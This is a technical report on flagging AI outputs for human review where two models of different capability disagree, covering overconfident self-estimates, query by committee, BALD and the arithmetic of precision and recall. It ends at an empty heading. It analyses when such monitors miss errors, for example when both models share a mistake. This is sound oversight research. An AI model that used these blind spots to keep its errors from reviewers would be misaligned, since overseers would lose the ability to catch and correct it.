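# Disagreement Between Models of Different Capability as a Signal for Oversight

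## The oversight problem and the idea of asking a second model

Human oversight of an AI system means people check what the system produces and correct or stop it when it goes wrong. Once a system produces more than people can read, they have to choose which outputs to check. One way to choose is to run a second AI model on the same inputs and send a person the outputs on which the two models differ. The second model may be stronger than the first, weaker, or about as good but trained differently. The idea resembles an older machine learning method called query by committee, in which several models vote and a person labels the examples on which they disagree.

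In this report, the answering model is the one whose output may need review, and the checking model supplies an answer or probabilities to compare with that output. Disagreement is a measured difference between the two models on one input. It can be a difference in the exact text of their answers, in the meaning of those answers regardless of wording, or in the probabilities the models assign. A flag marks an output for review because disagreement on it is high.

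Software teams can produce more code than people have time to review. At Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, code changes entering the main shared codebase rose from about 2,500 a day in May 2026 to more than 30,000 a day in September, according to Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*. The team that builds Claude Code, the company's programming tool, no longer tries to read everything line by line. A classifier sorts each change by risk and assigns it zero, one or two human approvers, though changes to some parts of the code always need a human approver. The team also counts the hours people spend repairing what bad code breaks, since skipping a review saves nothing if the time goes into repairs. The classifier allocates a review budget, which is the share of outputs that people have time to check.

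### Tokens, probabilities and two kinds of uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the text so far. It either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities. An answer whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Longer answers have more factors, which lowers the product, so practitioners usually average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

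The product is the chance that the model writes those words, not the chance that they are true. A model may split its probability among "1941", "in 1941" and "December 1941", so each gets a modest probability even though all are right. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out more generally that nothing a model computes while generating gives the probability that the whole answer is correct.

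Low probability can also have two different causes. Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much a model knows, because several continuations or answers are possible. If a model is asked for a girl's name beginning with M, no amount of training will single one out. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data or a larger model could reduce it. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of how well models judge their own certainty, and one question in it is what colour the kiosk on a certain Madrid street corner was on 1 April 2026. That question has a correct answer, but a model with no record of it can only guess. The difference matters to a reviewer, who will find nothing to correct in an output whose uncertainty was only aleatoric.

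### How to score a flag

Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that are flagged. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the review budget is 5%, or 50 answers. Reviewing 50 answers at random will find about five errors, for a precision of 10% and a recall of 5%. A flag that picks 50 answers, 30 of them wrong, has a precision of 60% and a recall of 30%. Even a perfect flag could not raise recall above 50%, because the budget covers only 50 of the 100 wrong answers.

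Both figures depend on the cut-off the operator chooses for turning a score into a flag. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output scores higher on the signal than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every wrong output scores higher than every right one.

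AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. A calibrated model is right on about 60% of the answers it gives with 60% confidence. Ranking matters more to an operator with a fixed review budget of, say, fifty outputs, who needs to find the worst fifty whatever their scores. Alves and Vermeersch point out that the operator can also fix bad calibration afterwards by rescaling the scores, but that rescaling can't fix a bad ranking.

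### Why a model's own confidence selects poorly

The signal that takes the least compute comes from the answering model alone. An operator can read the model's token probabilities, where the provider exposes them, or ask the model how sure it is.

A model's stated confidence is often far too high, but it can still be useful. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chances of solving open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempt them. Over the 87 problems that counted, its average estimate was 0.617, but it solved only nine, a rate of 0.103. The estimates still ranked the problems fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.714 for distinguishing solved from unsolved problems. Four of the nine successes were among the 17 problems with estimates of 0.75 or more. Nine successes is a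 small sample, but a mathematician with limited time would still do better following the estimates than ignoring them.

The ranking can also disappear when models judge finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 demanding programming tasks to coding agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. A second agent built on the same model reviewed each patch and estimated the chance that it was correct.

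| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

A hundred tasks are too few to distinguish any of these AUROC values from chance. In one case, the reviewing agent called a patch a correct and complete fix and put its chance of success at 92%, but the patch failed. Telling the agents to look for bugs before estimating lowered their estimates. It also improved the ranking somewhat for Gemini and Claude, but not for GPT.

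Alves and Vermeersch found much the same on a far smaller model, Google's Gemma 2 with two billion parameters, answering mostly reading-comprehension questions. Its self-reported scores ranked answers barely better than chance. They took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers, so an operator would have few cut-offs to choose from, and a cut-off of 0.5 would have accepted nearly every answer. Token probabilities did much better, but only when averaged over the answer itself, which gave an AUROC of 0.80. The AUROC fell to 0.64 when they were averaged over all the generated text, including formatting.

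Stated confidence is also more informative for some models and tasks than for others. On ffrench-Constant and colleagues' 200 questions, the best two of 15 models gave confidence figures about as accurate as a human volunteer's, while five did worse than a guesser who picks one of the four options at random and always reports 25%. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on judging which answer a seventeen-year-old had written, and reports that for five of them, stated confidence carried no information about correctness or tended to be higher for wrong answers. The models differed reliably in their average confidence, so a confidence figure was better evidence of which model had produced it than of whether the answer was correct.

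Better calibration would not remove the hardest case, the confident error, in which a model gives a wrong answer high probability or repeats it each time someone asks. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) gives an example. When asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, confidently answered "1942" instead of 1941. Any cut-off on the model's own probabilities that flags this answer will also flag right answers given with the same confidence.

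Confident errors are fairly common. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers to questions where the model had the relevant knowledge, and found that 9% to 43% of them came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure. Many right answers came with low certainty. Asking the model the same question several times and checking whether its answer changes does not reliably catch these errors either, since *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) gives examples of wrong answers whose meaning hardly varied from one sample to the next.

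### What a second model adds

Gorbett and Jana gave the question about the war and the answer "1942" to another small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, which assigned the answer token a low probability. That low probability was a reason to recheck the answer, even though nothing in the answering model's own figures suggested a problem.

Programmers already do something similar by hand. The automated reviewers in Anthropic's process are all Claude models, and a developer who writes as paddo argued that votes from one model are not independent. In *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), paddo searched five weeks of logs and found 51 reviews in which another company's model checked a code change after Claude had reviewed it. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of them. About a quarter of all the second models' findings were wrong. These figures are rough because one large change supplied 12 of the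 29 reviews, some of the code had changed between the two reviews, and Claude decided which findings were real. The second models wrote critiques, whereas a checking model in the stricter sense only supplies an answer or probabilities to compare.

The difference in ability between the two models is likely to matter. The capability gap is the difference in their accuracy on a particular task, so the same two models can have different gaps on different tasks. Gorbett and Jana paired a one-billion-parameter Llama model with Qwen2.5-7B on several standard tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, the smaller model scored 43% and the larger 72%, a gap of 29 points. The gap was 10 points on trivia questions with a supporting text and 53 points on school arithmetic problems.

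### Hard, novel and wrong

People who propose flagging disagreement between models may be trying to find different things: hard inputs, on which many models fail; novel inputs, which are unlike the training data; or wrong outputs. Each can occur alone, but they often occur together, which makes it easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

An input can be hard for a model even when nothing about its subject is novel. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) describes a user of the social network Mastodon who told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) built 1,145 questions with comparable traps, and the best of 12 models avoided the trap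 in 54.8% of cases. They kept questions that a strong model had already got wrong, so the figure doesn't show how models perform in everyday use. The models could often supply the missing common sense once the researchers removed the misleading framing.

A hard input can still produce a correct output. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the right advice in 100 of 100 trials when its standing instructions consisted of a reasoning template alone, but in none of 20 trials when the same template was part of a fuller set of instructions. Each of the 100 correct answers was a response to a hard, familiar input and left a reviewer nothing to fix.

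An input can be novel without being hard or answered wrongly. Suppose an engineer invents a file format this morning in which a tilde marks a paid invoice and a caret marks an unpaid one. She explains the format to a model in a sentence and asks whether the invoice with the tilde has been paid. No training text contained the format, but almost any current model will answer correctly from the explanation. A model can also give a wrong answer to a question that is neither hard nor novel, such as "1942" when asked what year America entered World War II. The date is in many books, and most models get it right.

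Hard inputs, novel inputs and wrong outputs call for different responses. An operator might pass a hard input to a stronger model and treat a run of novel inputs as a sign that people have started using the system for something new. A person needs to correct a wrong output before anyone acts on it, and detecting wrong outputs matters most for oversight.

### The argument in five premises

The case for reviewing outputs on which two models disagree rests on five premises.

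1. **When an output is wrong, the checking model tends to differ from it.** Recall depends on this. The premise fails on every shared error, where both models give the same wrong answer and no disagreement appears.
2. **When an output is right, the checking model tends to agree with it.** Precision depends on this. A broken checking model that differed from everything would satisfy the first premise perfectly and bury the reviewers in correct answers.
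3. **Both tendencies hold across a capability gap.** An operator may want a cheap, weak model to check an expensive one, or may have nothing stronger than the answering model to check it with.
4. **Both tendencies hold on novel inputs.** Operators choose and tune a flag on data they already have, and then rely on it for inputs that nobody anticipated.
5. **A reviewer can settle the flagged cases.** Disagreement does not show which model is right, or whether either is. If the person who receives the flagged output cannot work that out, the flag has used up part of the review budget and corrected nothing.

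## Committees in active learning: disagreement as a reason to ask for a label

Long before today's language models existed, researchers used disagreement between models to choose which examples people should label. Speech recordings, for example, are plentiful, but to train a program to recognise speech, someone has to listen to them and write down the words, which is slow. Active learning reduces the number of labels needed by having the program pick the examples a person should label. Query by committee is one way to pick them, and its theory also gives conditions under which disagreement tracks error.

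### Why a split committee earns a label

*Query by Committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992) proposed training several models, the committee, on the same labelled examples. The next example to label is one that half the members classify as positive and half as negative.

The argument rests on the version space, which is the set of all rules that fit every label collected so far. A rule here is anything that assigns a label to each possible input, and the learner considers only rules of some fixed kind, such as thresholds on a single number. Each new label removes the rules that predicted the opposite. Suppose a fraction F of the version space predicts "positive" for some input. The expected information from its label, in bits, is

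H(F) = −F log₂ F − (1 − F) log₂ (1 − F)

If F is one half, the label provides one bit of information, because either answer eliminates half the remaining rules. If F is 0.99, the label provides only 0.08 bits on average, because the answer will probably be the one that nearly all the rules predicted.

For most models nobody can calculate F, because the version space has too complicated a shape. But if a committee's members are random draws from the version space, the share voting "positive" is an estimate of F.

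Seung and colleagues illustrate the gain with a guessing game. A hidden number lies between 0 and 1, and a person answers whether each guess is too high or too low. Guessing the midpoint of the remaining interval halves it every time, so ten guesses narrow it to less than a thousandth. Random guesses soon start to fall outside the remaining interval, where the answer is already known, so it takes about 2,000 of them to reach the same average width. A large committee comes close to the midpoint strategy.

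### What the theorem guarantees

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, proved a more general result for a committee of two. Their algorithm works through a stream of unlabelled inputs:

1. Take the next input from the stream.
2. Draw two rules at random from the version space and compare their predictions.
3. If the predictions match, discard the input.
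4. If they differ, ask for the label and remove every rule that contradicts it.
5. Stop after a long enough run of discarded inputs.

If a fraction F of the version space predicts "positive" for an input, the input passes this filter with probability 2F(1 − F), which is highest when the version space is evenly split.

Drawing inputs from a natural stream helps avoid two problems. An earlier method that built its own questions struggled with handwritten characters because many of the images it generated showed no recognisable character. Freund and colleagues also describe how questions can be informative and still leave the error high. Suppose a learner has to work out the pass marks of a maths exam and a history exam. If it asks only about maths scores, each answer can yield a full bit of information, but its overall error never falls below a fixed level because the history pass mark stays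 unknown. A committee that filters a stream of real scores avoids this because, once the maths pass mark is nearly settled, few maths scores cause disagreement and most questions concern history.

The theorem applies to classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, d. This is a measure of flexibility: the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. If each question has an expected yield of more than g bits, then with probability greater than 1 − δ the algorithm stops with an error rate below ε. The number of unlabelled inputs it examines has an upper bound, m, that grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. The number of labels it asks for is below

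(10(d + 1) / g) × ln(4m / δ)

which grows only with the logarithm of m. With d = 10, g = 0.672 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 3,700 labels for an error rate of 1% and about 4,100 for an error rate of 0.1%. The bounds are loose, but they show how little extra labelling a tenfold cut in error requires. Freund and colleagues proved the figure of 0.672 bits for one family of linear rules with uniformly distributed inputs, in any number of dimensions.

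The guarantee needs strong assumptions. Every label must be correct, the true rule must belong to the class that the learner is searching, and that rule must be drawn at random from a probability distribution that the learner knows, at least to within a bounded factor.

If the true rule and the committee members are all random draws from the version space, a member differs from the truth as often, on average, as it differs from another member. The rate of disagreement then equals the rate of error, so a long run of agreement is evidence that few errors remain. An overseer would like to rely on the same equality when comparing two language models, but it isn't guaranteed there, because both models may have learned the same falsehood from the same web pages. They would then agree with each other more often than either agrees with the truth.

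### The region of disagreement

*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) uses a similar idea without assigning probabilities to rules. It defines a region of uncertainty, now usually called the region of disagreement, as the set of inputs on which at least two rules in the version space give different labels. *Activized Learning* (Hanneke, 2011) describes the 1994 algorithm as taking unlabelled inputs in turn and asking for a label only when the input lies in this region. Outside the region, all rules consistent with the labels collected so far give the same answer.

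Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label is positive for inputs of 0.37 or more. The learner knows that there is a threshold but not where it is.

| Input | Action | Label | Region of disagreement afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Ask | Positive | 0 to 0.80 |
| 0.90 | Skip | – | 0 to 0.80 |
| 0.20 | Ask | Negative | 0.20 to 0.80 |
| 0.55 | Ask | Positive | 0.20 to 0.55 |
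| 0.10 | Skip | – | 0.20 to 0.55 |
| 0.70 | Skip | – | 0.20 to 0.55 |
| 0.35 | Ask | Negative | 0.35 to 0.55 |

Four labels have determined the labels of all seven inputs. The learner can now choose any threshold between 0.35 and 0.55, and it can misclassify only inputs in that interval. If the inputs are uniformly distributed, its error rate is at most 20%.

The algorithm treats every input in the region alike, whereas query by committee favours inputs that split the rules evenly. If the region runs from 0.35 to 0.55, two thresholds drawn at random from it disagree on an input of 0.45 half the time, but on an input of 0.36 less than a tenth of the time.

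Nobody can compute the exact region for a realistic neural network, so Cohn and colleagues approximated it with two networks. They trained one to call as few inputs positive as the labels allowed and the other to call as many positive as the labels allowed, then asked for labels for the inputs on which they disagreed. For comparison, they tried a single network and asked for labels for the inputs on which its output was neither clearly positive nor clearly negative.

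The single network could fail badly. One task was to recognise points inside either of two triangles, and in one run the initial random sample contained no points from the right-hand triangle. The network confidently classified that whole area as negative, and after ten rounds its questions focused entirely on the left-hand triangle. Networks trained on the examples the pair selected did consistently better. On a more practical task, predicting whether an electrical power system was at risk of overload, a single round of selection by the pair gave an error rate of 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for the same number of random examples.

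### Measuring how much a committee disagrees

Many models give probabilities as well as labels, which allows finer measures of disagreement. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) uses the example of a machine that flips coloured coins. The task is to predict heads or tails from a coin's colour, and four models each estimate the chance of heads.

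| Coin | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Votes for heads and tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 4 and 0 |
| Blue | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 2 and 2 |
| Green | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 3 and 1 |

**Vote entropy**, the measure they use, looks only at the votes. If V(c) of the k members vote for class c, it is

−Σ (V(c)/k) log₂ (V(c)/k)

summed over the classes and divided by the logarithm of k or of the number of classes, whichever is smaller. The division makes the score run from 0 to 1. With two classes the divisor is 1, so the green coin scores 0.75 × 0.415 + 0.25 × 2 = 0.81.

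**Divergence from the committee's average** uses the probabilities themselves. For each member, it compares the member's distribution P with the average distribution Q by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σ P(y) log₂ (P(y)/Q(y))

summed over the possible labels y, and then takes the mean over the members. For the green coin, the average chance of heads is 0.7575. The four divergences are 0.256, 0.000, 0.037 and 0.196 bits, with a mean of 0.123.

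**BALD**, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*. A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over the possible settings of a model's parameters, and a committee can serve as a sample from it. The score is

BALD = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction)

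where H is the entropy. This is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, or how many bits the label should reveal about which setting is right. It is high when the average prediction is uncertain but the individual members are confident. For the green coin it is 0.7992 − 0.6766 = 0.1226 bits, the same as the mean divergence. Steck and Jaakkola (2002), in *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains*, show that the two formulas always give the same number.

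| Coin | Entropy of average prediction (bits) | Vote entropy | Mean divergence, or BALD (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.98 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Blue | 1.00 | 1 | 0.007 |
| Green | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.123 |

Vote entropy ranks the blue coin first, because its estimates, 0.45 and 0.55, fall on opposite sides of one half. BALD ranks the green coin first, because the estimates for that coin are much further apart. One argument for BALD's order is that if the blue coin's true chance of heads is 0.45 or 0.55, picking the wrong side lowers accuracy by only ten percentage points.

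The entropy of the average prediction is the worst guide here. It gives high scores to the red and blue coins mainly because coin flips are unpredictable. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which more labels can't reduce. Houlsby and colleagues note that an earlier method had this fault and kept selecting the noisiest inputs. BALD subtracts the uncertainty that every member agrees on, leaving an estimate of the epistemic part.

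### Where the method fails

A single wrong label can permanently remove the correct hypothesis from a version space. In the threshold example, suppose the person labelling 0.55 mistakenly calls it negative. Only thresholds between 0.55 and 0.80 now fit the labels, which rules out the true one, and the algorithm never again queries anything below 0.55. Its later queries all get the label "positive", and the region of disagreement shrinks towards nothing. The learner ends up mislabelling every input between 0.37 and 0.55, and no disagreement remains to reveal the error.

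Freund and colleagues left open the problem of noisy labels. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan draw the committee from a probability distribution over models, so a wrong label makes some models less likely but eliminates none. Their method substantially reduced the labelling needed to train a program that tags words as nouns, verbs and so on.

Even with correct labels, the algorithm can fail if no committee member can express the true rule. Suppose the true label is positive from 0.37 upwards, except between 0.85 and 0.95, where it is negative. Once the learner has the label for 0.80, every remaining threshold classifies everything above 0.80 as positive. The committee members therefore agree on the wrong label between 0.85 and 0.95, so the algorithm skips 0.90, as it did in the table, and never discovers the exception. Adding more thresholds to the committee would not help. According to Steck and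 Jaakkola, all approaches to active learning assume that the model class can express the true rule.

A more flexible class of rules could include the exception, but Cohn and colleagues note that for a network with many hidden units, the region of disagreement can cover the entire input space until the network has learned the task well. When it does, selecting from that region is no better than selecting at random. Hanneke also reports that for many problems, including some very simple ones, active learning needs as many labels in the worst case as learning from random examples.

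Active learning methods can request labels for unusual inputs even when those labels do little to improve predictions. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) gives an example in which BALD, which measures the information gained about a model's parameters, grows without limit while the information gained about the prediction of interest falls to zero. One remedy is to favour typical inputs. In *Employing EM and Pool-Based Active Learning for Text Classification*, McCallum and Nigam (1998) gave preference to documents that resembled many others. Their improved method needed less than two-thirds as many labels as earlier versions of query by committee.

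Committee members can be outliers too. Hino and Eguchi (2022) point out in *Active Learning by Query by Committee with Robust Divergences* that committees often train on very little data, so a few outliers are likely, and that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is sensitive to them. Even in the coin example, the one model that gives the green coin a 0.48 chance of heads accounts for more than half of the total divergence. Hino and Eguchi propose measures that give outliers less influence, and these performed as well as the standard one or better.

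### Choosing comparisons for a reward model

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used disagreement to decide what to show human judges. They wanted to train agents on goals that are hard to write as a formula, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. A person watched two clips of the agent's behaviour, each lasting one to two seconds, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices to score behaviour, and the agent trained to raise its score.

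People could give feedback on less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, so the researchers tried to select useful comparisons. They trained several reward models on different random resamples of the human choices. Each model predicted which clip in a pair a person would prefer, and the researchers asked people to judge the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

They got mixed results. On some tasks, selecting by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing at random. They called the method a crude approximation and suggested choosing comparisons by the expected value of the information instead.

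Later researchers kept the disagreement rule as one option. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) applies it to a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, alongside a rule based on expected information gain. If a share p of the reward models prefers one clip, the disagreement score is p(1 − p). That is half the probability that two randomly drawn reward models disagree, so the score ranks pairs exactly as Freund and colleagues' two-member filter would. It also shares vote entropy's weakness from the blue coin example. Two clips of nearly equal quality can split the reward models evenly, even though the person's choice between them would provide very little information. This may partly explain why random selection sometimes did better.

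### Useful labels and wrong outputs

People use active learning to find labels that will improve a model, but oversight requires finding outputs that are wrong. *Galaxy Zoo* (2019), which uses BALD to choose galaxy images for people to classify, specifies that "informative" means informative for the model. When a committee splits evenly, the label gives the learner a full bit of information even if the answering model was right, in which case a reviewer would have nothing to correct.

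The coins show how much the two aims can differ. If a system always predicts the side that the committee's average probability favours, and those averages are accurate, it will be wrong on about 24% of green flips, 42% of red flips and half of blue flips. BALD would request labels for green coins, where there is most to learn. A reviewer looking for wrong predictions would find more of them among the red coins, on which the committee votes unanimously.

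Repeated errors also matter more to an overseer than to an active learner. If fifty customers ask the same question and a model gets it wrong every time, one label may be enough for the learner, but the overseer still has fifty wrong answers to correct. *BatchBALD* (2019) selects varied batches of examples to avoid such redundant labels.

The hardest examples are also not necessarily the most useful for training. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (Jukić, 2025) combined active learning with methods that adjust only a small number of a language model's parameters. These methods favoured moderately difficult examples, which Jukić considers key to efficient learning.

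The theory has a similar gap between finding a good rule and confirming that it is good. Hanneke describes problems in which active learning saves labels if the learner only has to find a good rule, but not if it must also confirm that the rule is good. Someone overseeing a system already in use needs that confirmation.

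## How often a disagreement marks an error: the arithmetic

Flagging disagreements is useful if reviewing the flagged outputs finds more errors than reviewing the same number of outputs chosen at random. That depends on how often each model is right when the other is wrong.

### Two possible answers

Suppose a model answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions with 95% accuracy, so 50 of its answers are wrong. Suppose also that a checking model is 70% accurate and that the two models' errors are independent, so the checking model is right 70% of the time whether or not the answering model is.

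| | Checking model right | Checking model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answering model right** | 665 | 285 |
| **Answering model wrong** | 35 | 15 |

With only two possible answers, the models disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. They disagree on 320 answers, including 35 of the 50 errors, for a recall of 70% and a precision of 10.9%, so reviewers read about eight correct answers for every wrong one. Reviewing 320 answers at random would find 16 errors, roughly half as many.

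Now suppose that the two models share 40 of the 50 errors, while their accuracies stay the same.

| | Checking model right | Checking model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Answering model right** | 690 | 260 |
| **Answering model wrong** | 10 | 40 |

The 270 flags catch ten errors, a precision of 3.7%. Reviewing 270 answers at random would catch 13 or 14. The operator would find more errors by reviewing 270 answers on which the models agree, since 5.5% of those are wrong.

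In general, a flag beats random review if disagreement is more likely on wrong answers than on right ones. With two possible answers, that means

P(checker right, given answerer wrong) > P(checker wrong, given answerer right)

The two sides of the condition are 70% and 30% in the first table, and 20% and 27% in the second. If the models' errors are independent, the condition only requires the checking model to be right more than half the time. For this pair of models, flagging disagreements is no better than random review if they share at least 37 errors.

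The odds that a flagged answer is wrong equal the odds that any answer is wrong multiplied by the ratio of the two sides. In the first table, 1 to 19 multiplied by 7/3 is 7 to 57, a precision of 10.9%. If the answering model improves to 99% accuracy, the odds start at 1 to 99 and the precision falls to 2.3%. The checking model still flags 70% of the wrong answers and 30% of the correct ones, but in 1,000 answers that is now 7 errors and 297 false alarms.

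### What the capability gap does to precision

There is a shortcut for two-answer questions. Let e₁ be the answering model's error rate, e₂ the checking model's error rate, and d the share of questions on which they disagree. Then

precision = 1/2 + (e₁ − e₂) / 2d

In each disagreement, exactly one model is wrong. Shared errors add equally to both error rates, so they cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. For the first table, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.25/0.64, or 10.9% again.

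When two models are equally accurate, precision is therefore always 50%, and shared errors reduce only recall. The next table keeps the answering model at 95% accuracy and varies the checking model's accuracy. Fractions are averages.

| Checking model's accuracy | Shared errors | Flags | Errors caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 15 (independent) | 320 | 35 | 10.9% | 70% |
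| 70% | 40 | 270 | 10 | 3.7% | 20% |
| 95% | 2.5 (independent) | 95 | 47.5 | 50% | 95% |
| 95% | 40 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20% |
| 99% | 0.5 (independent) | 59 | 49.5 | 83.9% | 99% |
| 99% | 10 | 40 | 40 | 100% | 80% |

When the checking model is weaker, the share of disagreements that mark an error on such questions is always less than half, because the answering model is right in most of them. A weaker checking model can still be useful when errors are rare and reviewers have time. Tests described later show how weaker checking models perform in practice.

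### More than two possible answers

When a question has many possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. An error escapes only if the checking model gives the same wrong answer. The condition for beating random review becomes

P(checker gives the same wrong answer, given answerer wrong) + P(checker wrong, given answerer right) < 1

Suppose the 95% and 70% models, with independent errors, answer questions with four options. If the checking model spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it repeats the answering model's mistake on only 10% of the 50 errors, so the flag catches 45 of them instead of 35. Under these assumptions, the checking model only has to beat random guessing for the flag to be informative, which on four options means an accuracy above 25%.

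Precision hardly changes, though. The 285 false alarms come from questions that only the checking model gets wrong, and adding answer options does not reduce their number. Even if the flag caught all 50 errors, its precision would be 14.9%.

The case with 40 joint errors changes more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one large collection of benchmark results, two models that are both wrong give the same answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, 24 of the 40 joint errors stay hidden and 16 show up as disagreements. Of the 286 flags, 26 then mark errors, a precision of 9.1%. That is better than random review, whereas the yes-or-no version did worse.

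Free-text answers cause more false alarms if a program compares their exact wording. For example, it would count "1941" and "December 1941" as a disagreement although both are right.

### Are the hardest inputs the ones that split the models?

People often assume that disagreement at least marks hard inputs, even if it misses some errors. A standard model from educational testing, the Rasch model, shows when this fails. It gives each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets

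P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A question's difficulty is therefore the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of getting it right. Researchers now use the formula with language models as the test takers. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), for example, uses it to rank benchmark questions by difficulty.

Give the answering model an ability of 2 and the checking model an ability of 0, and let them answer yes-or-no questions.

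| Difficulty | Answering model right | Checking model right | Models disagree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98% | 88% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 0 | 88% | 50% | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 61% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| 4 | 12% | 2% | 13% | 99.8% |

Disagreement peaks at a difficulty of 1, halfway between the two models' abilities, and falls equally on both sides. The models disagree as rarely on the hardest questions, which both usually get wrong, as on the easiest, which both usually get right.

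The flag's precision is 12% in every row because difficulty cancels out of the odds that a flagged answer is wrong, leaving e^(0 − 2). At a difficulty of −2, the flag is useful because only 2% of the answering model's outputs are wrong. At a difficulty of 4, 88% of them are wrong, and a reviewer who reads only the flagged answers sees mostly the few that are right.

This result depends on what makes a question hard. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question is right half the time, so an accuracy of 12% means the question misleads it, as the car-wash question misled four assistants. If hard questions only make models guess, so that accuracy never falls below 50%, the two models disagree on 7% of questions at a difficulty of −2 and on 50% at a difficulty of 4. Disagreement then marks the hard questions but barely helps to find the errors among them. Of the flagged answers at a difficulty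 of 4, 45% are wrong, compared with 44% of all answers at that difficulty.

Open-ended questions fall in between. If two models give the same answer in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, they disagree on 13% of questions at difficulty −2, 69% at difficulty 1 and 48% at difficulty 4. They now disagree more often on the hardest questions than on the easy ones, but less often than on questions of medium difficulty.

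The Rasch model is a simplification, and richer versions fit real results better. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares them on the multiple-choice exam MMLU and on school mathematics problems in eleven languages. On MMLU's English business questions, the measure of misfit was 0.108 for the Rasch model, 0.066 for a version in which questions also differ in how sharply they separate strong models from weak ones, and 0.062 for a version that also allows for guessing. The small improvement from adding guessing suggests that it matters less there than differences in how sharply questions separate models.

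A single ability score also leaves out what each model is good at. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) adds a term for this by placing models and questions in a shared space, where the distance between them affects the chance of a right answer. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026) tested nine small models. A three-billion-parameter Qwen model was the best overall, but a one-billion-parameter OLMo model that was among the weakest overall did best on school arithmetic. If the OLMo model were used to check the Qwen model, the checker would be the stronger of the two on arithmetic questions.

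### Two kinds of independence

The first table assumed that errors are independent across the whole set of questions. The Rasch model assumes only that they are independent on each question once its difficulty is known, so errors can still cluster on the same questions.

Suppose half the questions have a difficulty of −2 and half a difficulty of 4. The answering model is wrong on 45% of them and the checking model on 55%. If their errors were independent across the whole set, both would be wrong on 25%, but under the Rasch model the figure is 43%. The overlap is larger because both models fail on most of the hard half, even though neither has copied the other or learned from the same faulty source. Only 12% of flagged answers are wrong, compared with 45% of answers picked at random.

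Real results cluster in the same way. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that on one set of language-understanding questions, all 32 models contradicted the human reference answer on 38 items. If the models erred independently, the expected number would be far below one. The paper adds that variation in difficulty could also produce such clusters, so they do not prove that the models share a specific flaw. The cause does not change the number of missed errors, but it matters to an operator choosing a checking model. A differently trained model may avoid a shared flaw, while questions that are hard for everybody call for a more capable one.

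### What agreement alone reveals about accuracy

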